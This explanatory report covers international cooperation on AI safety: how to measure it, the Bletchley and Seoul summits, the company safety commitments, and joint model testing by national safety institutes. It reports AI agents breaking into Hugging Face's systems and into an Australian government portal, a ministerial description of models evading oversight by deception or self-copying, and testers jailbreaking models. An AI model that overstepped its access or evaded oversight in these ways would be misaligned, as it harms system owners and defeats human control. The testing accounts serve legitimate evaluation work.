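# International cooperation on AI safety, and how it compares with cooperation on other technologies

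## What counts as cooperation on AI safety, and how can its level be measured?

International cooperation on AI safety is what governments do together to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Most of it dates from 2023, when the United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Governments have since held more summits, founded national institutes that test AI models, linked those institutes in a network and commissioned a shared scientific report. The United States and China have also opened bilateral talks. Whether this is a lot for such a new problem depends on what one counts as cooperation and which older technology one compares it with.

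### Frontier AI and harm across borders

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data, and it is general-purpose if it can handle many different tasks, such as writing, programming and making images. Because new models keep replacing the most capable ones, an agreement that names today's models goes out of date quickly, while one that refers to "the frontier" also covers future models.

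The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI risks into three groups. Malicious use includes fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Malfunctions range from unreliability to loss of control. Systemic risks are effects on society as a whole, such as upheaval in the labour market. The report's glossary calls a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction, which leaves out systemic risks. "AI safety" has the same narrower meaning here.

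People use "loss of control" for events of very different severity. Bengio and colleagues mean a system that operates outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body of 40 experts, uses a less demanding definition in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which requires only that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The panel was examining an incident that summer in which AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned that a local failure could spread across national borders.

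Something similar had already happened in Australia. On 18 June 2026 an agent belonging to the American company OpenAI broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI told the government twelve weeks later, in an email to a department's generic address, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). Officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them twelve days after the email. The damage was slight, since the agent reached no personal information, but Australia learned of the breach only because a foreign company chose to report it.

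Open-weight models can also spread harm across borders, because their developers publish the weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, and anyone anywhere can download them. Misuse of these models is especially hard to prevent and trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the work by Bengio and colleagues. The Next Web (2026) reported from the UN panel's preliminary findings that two countries hold about 90 per cent of the computing power used to train the most capable systems. Most governments therefore face a risk that they have little power to regulate at its source.

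### Forms of cooperation

Cooperation can require a government to do as little as attend talks or as much as admit foreign inspectors to its laboratories. One example of such talks is the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, scheduled for July 2026 in Geneva, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In a political declaration, such as the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, governments publicly endorse a text that is not legally binding.

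Shared technical work can go ahead without any agreement on policy. The *International AI Safety Report*, for example, has more than 100 contributing experts and an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, but it makes no specific policy recommendations. A standing body, such as the UN's scientific panel, goes further because its membership and mandate outlast any one meeting.

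Treaties are legally binding on the states that ratify them. Some also provide for verification, which lets each party check that the others are complying. Inspection is the most intrusive form of verification, and the usual model for it is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. In spring 2023, three founders of OpenAI proposed a similar agency for "superintelligence", AI far beyond human ability, and the UN Secretary-General supported the idea. In March 2024, the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* judged that the search for a single institution had faded. It expected a "regime complex" of overlapping bodies, some open to every state, some limited to a few, and some with companies as members. If that forecast is right, there will be no single agreement to assess, so cooperation will have to be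 measured separately for each body.

### Six measures

Six measures capture most of what people mean by strong cooperation. Breadth is how many states take part, and whether they include the leading powers and rivals. For AI, which states take part matters more than how many, because a text with fifty signatures but without the United States or China would miss most frontier development. Speed is the time from the first serious public alarm to each step of cooperation.

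Obligation, precision and delegation come from the study of international law. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, wanted to describe how law-like an international arrangement is, and broke the question into three:

- Obligation is how far a commitment legally binds the states that make it, so that the general rules and procedures of international law apply to their conduct.
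- Precision is how exactly the rules say what states must do.
- Delegation is how much authority outside parties have to interpret and apply the rules, to settle disputes and possibly to make further rules.

All three are matters of degree, and each can vary independently. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but gives almost no authority to third parties. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on European security, was moderately precise and explicitly not binding. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer is binding, but most of its commitments are so general that they amount to encouragement. Drafters can also weaken an obligation without dropping it. Most arms control treaties, for example, let a party withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

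Abbott and colleagues provide a scale for scoring each measure. The precision scale runs from texts so vague that nobody can determine whether conduct complies to rules that leave only narrow issues of interpretation. The scale for delegation of rule-making runs from a forum for negotiations to binding regulations with central enforcement.

Abbott and colleagues do not treat these scales as a ranking, and hold that no form of legalization is inherently superior. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, add that states, firms and activists often prefer the softer forms. *The Concept of International Delegation*, a later law article, points out that high precision may go with low delegation, because an exact rule leaves an outside body little to decide. For example, when governments met in 1998 to found the International Criminal Court, the United States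 pressed for exact definitions of every crime because it wanted the court to have less discretion.

None of this shows whether an agreement changes what states do. Abbott and colleagues left compliance and stringency out of their definition so that other researchers could test whether law-like agreements work better. The missing measure is depth, which *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) defines as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

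"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" replies to scholars who found that states mostly keep their treaties with hardly any enforcement, and who concluded that enforcement matters little. It uses an example about school orchestras. A school board member counts the wrong notes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its rehearsals by 75 per cent. She hears equally few in both and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestra that rehearses less may have switched to easier pieces. States similarly choose which commitments to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break, so high compliance may only show that they promised little.

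A small model by Downs and colleagues supports this. In it, two countries each have tariffs of 100 per cent. Both gain from a mutual cut, but each gains more, for a while, by cheating while the other complies. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from complying, so the threatened punishment, a return to high tariffs, must last longer to deter cheating. With their numbers, the threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

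Most of the historical cases that Downs and colleagues cite fit their theory. SALT II, a US-Soviet arms agreement, reduced launchers but left room for 50 to 70 per cent more nuclear weapons, close to what both sides were planning anyway. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and its parties cheated. The United States built two aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and Japan broke the rules systematically. The missile cuts at the end of the Cold War fit less well, since they look deep but had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system, whose behaviour would supply the baseline, no longer existed.

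That may be right, but it shows a weakness in measuring depth, which compares what happened with what would have happened without the agreement. Researchers have to estimate the latter from either the status quo at signing or the trend in the years before. In a field that changes as fast as AI, these two baselines can produce very different estimates.

### Two invented agreements

Suppose that seven months after a serious public scare about AI, ten countries, including the two rival powers that lead in AI, endorse a declaration. They say that they will "work towards" proper testing of frontier models and that the text is not legally binding. No outside body oversees it. Still, four of the ten governments set up testing institutes that they had not planned.

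Four years after the scare, three allies, one of them a leading AI power, ratify a treaty. Thirty days before release, developers must submit for testing any model trained with more than a stated amount of compute, and a joint inspectorate can block the release. Any party may leave on six months' notice. All three countries already required such tests under their own laws.

Scored from 0 to 3 on each measure, the two might come out like this:

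| Measure | Ten-country declaration | Three-country treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 3: both leading powers, though rivals | 1: allies only, one leading power |
| Obligation | 0: expressly not binding | 2: binding, with an exit on notice |
| Precision | 0: nobody could show a breach | 3: fixed threshold and deadline |
| Delegation | 0: no outside body | 3: inspectors can block a release |
| Depth | 2: four unplanned institutes | 1: only the joint inspection is new |
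| Speed | 3: seven months | 1: four years |

Adding up the columns gives the treaty 11 and the declaration 8. But obligation, precision and delegation are all parts of legalization, so one could fairly average them and count the result once. That reverses the ranking, with the declaration at 8 and the treaty at 5.7. The depth score depends on the laws countries already have, so the same treaty would have scored 3 for depth if the three allies had had no testing laws.

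So the weights have to depend on which danger one has in mind. Somebody who fears a careless release by a company in one of the allied countries should prefer the treaty. But the treaty does little to prevent a race between the two leading powers, because one of them never joined. For somebody who fears that race, a vague text signed by both powers may be worth more, at least as a beginning. Vague agreements do sometimes lead to precise ones. The ozone convention of 1985, for example, was followed by a far more precise protocol in 1987.

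### When the clock starts

Measuring the speed of cooperation requires a starting date, and there are at least three possible dates for AI. The earliest is that of the first expert warnings. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, observes that ideas about AI's risks to human safety and national security accompanied the technology from its inception. AI became a serious research field in the 1950s, so by this measure governments took about seventy years to hold a summit on its safety.

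Another candidate is 2019, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich democracies, adopted its principles on AI. Forty-two countries initially signed up. The principles ask, among other things, that AI systems be robust, secure and safe, but they set no tests or thresholds and, as a recommendation, are not legally binding. Their wording has lasted, though with revisions. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces official definitions of AI from the OECD to the UN panel's 2026 report and argues that the revisions obscure the role of human developers. In 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics; the United States was not a member at the time. Before 2023, then, governments shared some non-binding principles about AI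 in general but had little that dealt with frontier models.

The third date is the public alarm of spring 2023, after the chatbot ChatGPT had made the technology familiar. An open letter called for a moratorium on some AI development, but Vermeer notes that even many of its signatories ignored the call. The summit at Bletchley Park took place about seven months after that spring and more than four years after the 2019 OECD principles, which predate the alarm and so were not a response to it.

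A fair comparison starts from the same kind of event for every technology. Public alarm seems a better starting point than expert warnings, because experts warn of many things and a warning few people have heard puts little pressure on a government. For nuclear weapons, that means starting from Hiroshima rather than from physicists' earlier worries. This choice makes the record on AI look better, because it leaves out decades of neglect before the public became alarmed.

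### Which cases people remember

Selection bias also affects the choice of precedents. States choose treaties they can keep, and later writers choose their examples from those treaties. People who want a model for AI think of nuclear non-proliferation or the ozone layer. They seldom mention the international effort to govern human reproductive cloning, which, Vermeer notes, failed for lack of agreement on the ethics. If cooperation on AI is compared only with successes, it will look weak because of how the examples were chosen.

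Vermeer's study examined nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these four mainly because influential people were already proposing to borrow from their governance for AI, and also wanted cases that differed from one another. Vermeer compared them on their security or safety risks, their barriers to entry, whether they have physical parts that somebody can control, and whether they are dual-use, meaning they serve both civilian and military ends.

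The list includes failures. American export controls on encryption probably slowed its spread, but determined users still obtained it, and the controls left weak standards that still cause security problems. Genetic engineering had mixed results. Researchers everywhere observed a voluntary moratorium on certain DNA experiments in the 1970s, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies, in breach of Chinese regulations.

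This is a sensible way to test the analogies that people already use. But it is a poor guide to how often cooperation succeeds, because a technology makes such a list only if its governance model is well known enough for somebody to recommend. Two of the four cases also involve little cooperation between governments. The encryption case is mostly about the US government and American companies, and the Internet case is mostly about engineers and the agencies that funded them. Judging whether cooperation on AI has done unusually well also requires looking at attempts that achieved little, including treaties that states signed but never brought into force, such as the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

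## What did governments agree at the Bletchley and Seoul summits?

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and that they would study the danger together. Six months later, in Seoul, a smaller group of governments announced plans to link their testing institutes. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU planned to draft proposals on when AI risks become severe, and 16 companies pledged not to build or release models whose risks they could not contain. Commentators have often treated these separate texts as one, although their signatories differ, and this makes some of them look stronger than they are.

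### How the first summit came about

The UK government announced the Bletchley summit on 7 June 2023, a week after dozens of experts had compared the danger from AI to pandemics and nuclear weapons. Rishi Sunak quoted that warning in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), a few days before the meeting. He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over it and that some experts thought the worst would never happen. He argued for acting anyway because the developers themselves were worried and were the only people testing their models.

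Sunak wanted the summit to produce a first international statement on the risks of AI, a scientific report by experts whom the attending countries would nominate, and closer work with AI companies. He did not propose a treaty or a British law, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Two of his representatives, Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, led the negotiations in the months before the summit, according to Bletchley Park.

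About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended the Bletchley summit, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The Institute for Government (2023), a British think tank, noted complaints before the summit that the guest list was too narrow and that the agenda focused too much on hypothetical disasters. The US vice-president confirmed her attendance only about a week before the opening.

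Most of the argument was about China. LBC's *China invited to Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (2023) reported that the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed China's invitation in September, after the arrest of a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act had strained relations with Beijing. Cleverly argued that Britain could not protect its public from AI while excluding a leading AI nation. HuffPost UK's *China invited to UK AI summit despite Commons spy row* reported both his argument and the opposing view of Iain Duncan Smith, a former leader of Cleverly's party, who thought that engaging with China only made Britain look weak.

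Liz Truss, a former prime minister, wrote to Sunak asking him to reconsider inviting China, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). The Independent quoted her as arguing that no reasonable person expected China to abide by whatever the summit agreed. That objection would carry more weight against a treaty, but the text China went on to endorse contains almost nothing that a government could break.

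Britain did not list China among the "like-minded" participants in the senior session on the second day of the meeting, and China's delegate, Vice-Minister Wu Zhaohui, does not appear in the group photograph. But his ministry said the next day that he had attended the session, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). Britain declined to explain the omission.

### The Bletchley Declaration

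In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". This could happen because people misuse a model on purpose, or because of "unintended issues of control", where a model does not do what its makers meant. The governments were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and AI's capacity to amplify disinformation. They also acknowledged that the risks are hard to predict because nobody fully understands what these models can do.

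The United States and China had never before signed the same statement about losing control of AI. But the governments did not define "catastrophic" or mention extinction, which Sunak had raised in his speech six days earlier.

The governments are much vaguer about what to do. The strongest verb they use is "resolve"; most of the others are "affirm", "recognise", "note" and "welcome". They resolve to sustain and widen their cooperation on frontier AI, to support an international network of scientific research, and to keep talking. Their agenda is to build a common scientific understanding of the risks together, and for each country to build its own "respective risk-based policies", with better testing tools, more public-sector expertise and more openness from companies.

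The central promise of the Bletchley Declaration is to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". Each government decides for itself when action is appropriate, and the text uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times. The word "must" appears only once, in the statement that safety "must be considered across the AI lifecycle", which doesn't specify who must consider it.

The Declaration's language on developers is slightly firmer. The governments affirm that companies building unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for their safety, including by testing them. They also encourage everyone involved to be open about plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities. The Declaration does not require companies to hand their models to anyone. It also does not call on developers to submit frontier models for safety testing, although *The AI Seoul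 Summit*, a briefing by the American think tank CSIS, describes it as doing so.

The Bletchley Declaration sets no threshold for capability or computing power and no testing standard, and it creates no reporting procedure or secretariat. It does not mention military AI or open-weight models. The only date it gives is 2024, when the signatories hoped to meet again.

People at the summit did discuss stronger measures. According to the UK government's summary, several participants thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Some suggested that, in certain circumstances, governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe. Participants also discussed government testing of models early in training, and an infallible off-switch for AI that runs critical infrastructure. They left all of this for later summits. The discussions probably could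 not have changed the Declaration, because governments had negotiated it for months beforehand and published it on the first day.

Every country present, including China, also agreed to support a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (UK government, *"State of the Science" Report*, 2023). This became the *International AI Safety Report*. It was the most concrete thing the whole group agreed on, and it required little of each country beyond nominating an expert. New Zealand joined the Declaration in October 2024.

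### A testing plan for a smaller group

On the second day a much smaller group agreed a plan for testing models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the G7 countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan), Australia, South Korea, Singapore and the EU, along with the major American developers and the French company Mistral AI. It does not list China, India, Brazil or Indonesia, which had all endorsed the Declaration the day before.

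Participants at the Bletchley summit acknowledged the need to test new models for dangers to national security and public safety, before and after release. Governments planned, "depending on their circumstances", to invest in their own testing capacity. They also planned to share results with the countries where a company would deploy the model, if they could do so safely, and to "work towards" shared methods. Britain launched the AI Safety Institute, whose first job was to be ready in time for the next generation of models.

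The document is a statement by the British chair recording what the participants had "recognised" and "acknowledged". Nobody signed a contract or treaty. The chair's summary adds that the companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. Sunak, in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), called the result a "landmark agreement" between companies and "like-minded governments", so it did not include everyone at Bletchley.

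### Three government texts from Seoul

South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. They planned it as a smaller event, with leaders meeting online on the first day and ministers meeting in person on the second. Governments issued three texts, and companies issued a fourth. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes all three government texts.

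The leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed the Seoul Declaration, the same governments that backed the Bletchley testing plan. They "affirm", "recognize", "support" and "call for" various things, but only "note" the company commitments, which is a weak form of acknowledgment. They treat innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety and support the creation of more safety institutes, but the declaration sets no deadline. CSIS saw some merit in the complaint that adding innovation and inclusivity diluted what had made Bletchley distinctive.

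The same eleven parties annexed a Statement of Intent on safety science. It is narrower and more useful, because it lists things that institutes could do together: exchange information about models' capabilities and risks, monitor incidents, and build tests and datasets. Even here, the governments only "express our shared intent to take steps toward fostering" a common scientific understanding, and the steps "may include" the items on the list. The statement ends with a "shared ambition" to develop an international network, again with no date, and the Network followed in November.

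Ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted the third text, the Seoul Ministerial Statement. They described severe risks in more detail than anyone had at Bletchley. One example is a model that gives non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, meaningful help in making or using chemical or biological weapons. Another is a model that evades human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without permission.

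The ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. Landi (2024), in *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI*, reported that countries would develop an internationally recognised threshold under the agreement. The ministers promised less, because they could meet their deadline by circulating a draft that nobody adopted.

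Compared with the Bletchley list, the ministers' statement gained Mexico and New Zealand and lost Brazil, Ireland and China. China did attend the ministers' session, though. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024) names it among the main participants but not among the countries that adopted the text, and Landi also reported that it took part in the talks without signing. According to CSIS, the hosts had invited China only to the ministers' meeting, which at least partly explains its absence from the two leaders' texts.

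Across both summits, the Chinese government joined only the Bletchley Declaration and the agreement to support the scientific report. The one Chinese name in the Seoul documents is that of a company, Zhipu.ai.

### How the company commitments work

Sixteen organisations agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Zhipu.ai from China, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more had joined by February 2025.

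In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), companies agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models, including before release. They also agreed to set thresholds for severe risk, above which they would consider the risk intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain how they would stay below those thresholds and what they would do if a model reached them. Each company promised to publish a safety framework covering all of this by the summit in France. If no safeguard can bring the risk back under the threshold, companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

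Suppose a company decides that none of its models may talk an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen, then finds in testing that a new model can. The company does not have to stop yet, because the threshold applies to the risk that remains after safeguards. It trains the model to refuse such requests, blocks suspicious accounts and tests again. If the safeguards work, it may release the model. If skilled testers can still get the instructions, and nothing else the company tries prevents this, it has promised to stop, even if a competitor is about to release something similar.

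This rule sets a condition and a consequence, unlike anything in the texts by governments. But the company applies it almost entirely by itself. It chooses the threshold, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judges whether the model has crossed it and whether the safeguards are good enough. It may change its approach later if it publishes the change and the reasons. It may also withhold commercially sensitive details from the public, though it should still share more with trusted parties such as its home government. Under the last paragraph, companies should explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in checking all this.

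Two companies could therefore set different thresholds and reach opposite decisions about identical models without either breaking its commitment. Yi Zeng, who directs a Chinese research centre on long-term AI, raised a version of this problem that day in the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, asking for thresholds that are interoperable across companies and countries. In the same release, Bengio welcomed the pledge to halt dangerous models but said that regulation would obviously have to accompany it.

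"Home government" means the government of the country where the company has its headquarters, which for most signatories is the United States. A country whose citizens only use the models has no specific role under the commitments, although the Bletchley testing plan included sharing test results with such countries.

Some of the wording is also too loose for a regulator to check. Companies are to assess risks "as appropriate, before and during training", but the text does not specify what they should tell anyone at that stage. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (January 2025) addresses this gap. It suggests, for example, that companies could disclose when a training run will start and end, how much computing power it will use, whether the data include biological sequences, and how capable they expect the model to be. A regulator could check most of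 those items.

### How law-like the texts are

The table scores the six texts from 0 to 3 on each of the three measures of legalization. A text scores 0 for precision if it is too vague for anyone to show a breach.

| Text | Who joined | Chinese government? | Deadline | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, EU | Yes | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
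| Bletchley testing plan | 10 countries, EU, companies | No | None for governments | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Seoul Declaration | 10 countries, EU | No | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seoul Statement of Intent | 10 countries, EU | No | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries, EU | No | Proposals before the France summit | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies at first | No (one Chinese company) | Frameworks by the France summit | 0 | 2 | 0 |

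The wording of the commitments clearly supports the zeros for obligation. The governments wrote "resolve" and "intend" rather than the "shall" that governments use to bind themselves, and they did not provide for ratification. The companies called their own commitments voluntary.

These texts delegate little authority, though this is slightly less obvious because Bengio's scientists and the new institutes are separate from the politicians. The scientists have no authority to interpret what anyone promised. The institutes belong to individual governments, and none of these texts gives an institute the power to block an AI release.

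Precision is where there is something to argue about.

The company commitments get a 2 because anyone can check whether a company published a framework on time, and because the stop rule is exact once a company has set its thresholds. They fall short of a 3 because the companies set those thresholds themselves. A stricter reader might give them a 1. Either way, precision rose between November and May, and it rose most in the company commitments, the only text in which no government promised anything. The group of eleven did not write more precisely than the larger groups, and two of its three texts score zero throughout.

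### Breakthrough or pageantry?

A week after Bletchley, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar called the summit a "major diplomatic breakthrough" in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (2023). He was then president of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. His main evidence was a joint commitment by 28 governments and leading companies to test advanced models for safety before release. He wrote that Britain had persuaded China, Brazil, India and Indonesia to sign it.

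Those four countries endorsed the Declaration but did not join the testing plan, and Cuéllar seems to have treated the two as one agreement. The mistake matters because a pre-release testing agreement that included China would have been a breakthrough. Cuéllar was not a neutral observer. He told his readers that Carnegie staff had helped with parts of the summit and had argued for a commitment to test models before release.

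Cuéllar's other evidence is stronger. The summit started a scientific report with Chinese support and led to further summits. He also stressed that officials had built trust by meeting one another, many for the first time. This is plausible, but the texts cannot confirm it.

Eleven months later, Raluca Csernatoni took nearly the opposite view in *The AI Governance Arms Race* (2024), published by Carnegie's European centre. She described "summit pageantry", in which leaders gather with great publicity and produce symbolic declarations and voluntary promises. She faulted both Bletchley and Seoul for producing no binding rules that could pause the development of dangerous AI.

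The wording fully supports her point about obligation. Some early evidence does too. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that three of the four developers that agreed to pre-release testing at Bletchley had not provided access by April 2024. But a binding pause is a demanding test for meetings whose host had said beforehand that he would not rush to regulate. She also describes the Seoul commitments as publishing safety protocols for transparency, which leaves out the promise not to develop or deploy a model at all. That promise is more than symbolic, though it is weak because companies police it themselves.

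Csernatoni also omits the new AI safety institutes. By May 2024 Japan, South Korea and Canada had followed Britain and the United States in announcing one, according to CSIS, though no text from either summit obliged them to. This is the best evidence that the summits changed what governments did. It is harder to judge how much credit the summits deserve, because Britain had already put £100 million into an AI safety taskforce and announced its own institute a week before the Bletchley summit.

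## What do the national AI safety institutes do together?

Nine countries and the European Union have linked their AI safety institutes in a network. Its members test models together and write guidance for other testers, but they cannot make a company hand over a model or delay a release. Competent teams often get different scores when they test the same model, and much of the members' joint work has gone into this basic problem.

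### The British and American institutes

Britain's institute grew out of the country's AI taskforce, and the United States announced its own in the week of the Bletchley summit. The American institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Neither institute is a regulator. Their staff run benchmarks, which are fixed, scored sets of questions or tasks. They also give models software tools and a task, such as breaking into a practice computer, and they try "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Anybody can test a released model this way, but testing one before release requires the developer's consent. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the American institute test their models before release.

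On 1 April 2024, the British and American governments signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding. They planned to align their methods, exchange staff, share what they learned about models, and run at least one joint test on a publicly available model. By June, the British institute had tested a nearly finished version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared its results with the Americans, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (Stein-Perlman, 2024). Stein-Perlman guessed that the British testers had only shallow access, because he expected Anthropic to have mentioned anything deeper. The depth of access matters because a tester who sees only the finished product, with its refusals in place, can mistake a model's refusal to do something for an inability to do it.

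The institutes published their first joint results on 19 November 2024, in US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, four weeks after Anthropic released the model. The work was joint only in a loose sense, since the two teams ran "separate but complementary tests", as MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) reported. The tests covered biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. For biology, the report gave only the American results.

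With bioinformatics software, the model performed about as well as human experts on some biological research tasks. Testers also got around its built-in safeguards in most of their attempts. The Center for AI Policy found both results alarming in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*. This advocacy group wanted more government testing, but the weakness of the safeguards was not in dispute.

In December 2024, the US and UK AI safety institutes reported on OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). In the US institute's tests, o1 solved 45 per cent of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35 per cent for the best earlier model. Neither institute had any say in whether OpenAI released o1.

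### The Network and what it cannot do

The institutes founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, six months after the Seoul Statement of Intent announced that goal. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. At the founding meeting they issued a joint statement on how to assess the risks of advanced AI, listing six principles, including transparency and reproducibility, according to BABL AI's *Global Collaboration on AI Safety Launched with Inaugural Convening in San Francisco*.

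The Network is not based on a treaty. It has no inspectors and cannot certify a model, and its members do not have to act on what they find. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) tells readers not to treat its results as an indication of whether any system is safe or appropriate for release.

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) defended a loose arrangement in *Network architecture for global AI policy*. They argued that a central authority would be premature because the technology changes too fast, and that overlapping efforts work as natural experiments, some of which will fail without causing the others to fail. Their model is the internet, which runs on standards from loosely connected engineering bodies. The institutes have somewhat less influence over companies than this comparison suggests.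 A company has a strong reason to follow internet standards because it otherwise can't connect its customers to anyone else's, but it can release an AI model even if it ignores the Network.

### Three teams, one model

In their first exercise, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used public benchmarks that were already too easy for such a model because they wanted to study the testing process, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

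One benchmark consists of word problems in school mathematics. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples before each question, but the American institute scored 96.4 per cent, the British 94.8 and the Singaporean 89.9. The teams exchanged code, read one another's transcripts and found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different rules to extract the final number from the model's text. After these differences were fixed, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

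A second benchmark tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model makes something up. The American institute got a score of 82.7, Singapore's got 77.5 and Britain's got 73.3, though none of them had made a mistake. The American institute had told the model to reason step by step and had spent time refining its instructions, while the other two had used basic ones. Both approaches are defensible, since basic instructions show what a model does for an ordinary user and refined ones show what it can do for someone who tries hard. But if governments had agreed to require extra safeguards for any model that scored 80 on a test of dangerous skills, a gap like this would have put the same model above the threshold in one institute's test and below it in the other two.

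### Ten languages

The second exercise, published in February 2025, tested whether safeguards work in languages other than English. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts for two open-weight models, Mistral Large from France and Google's Gemma 2. The prompts covered ten languages, including Mandarin, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. Many sought help with crimes, privacy breaches or copyright violations, and some were jailbreaks. Singapore ran the tests in every language, and speakers of those languages at the institutes marked the replies. Japan and Australia also repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems to check whether the computing set-up affected the results.

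*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the markers judged 85 per cent of one model's replies acceptable and 74 per cent of the other's. Results in other languages were mostly slightly worse than in English. The models were weakest at resisting jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of them gave an acceptable reply to these only about half the time.

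Human marking is slow, so testers often have a second AI model grade the replies. Vij and colleagues compared this automated judge with the human markers and found that they disagreed on 19 per cent of the Japanese replies and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. The judge most often went wrong when a reply opened with a warning and then helped anyway. For example, it passed a reply that the human marker failed, to a prompt about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model had advised seeing a lawyer but also explained what condition the hair had to be in.

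Other disagreements came from differences in local standards and laws, not from the quality of the judge. Canada's institute marked the Cantonese replies by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants to the country. It also found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because the poem had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. Even if institutes align their code, the same reply may be lawful in one member country and unlawful in another.

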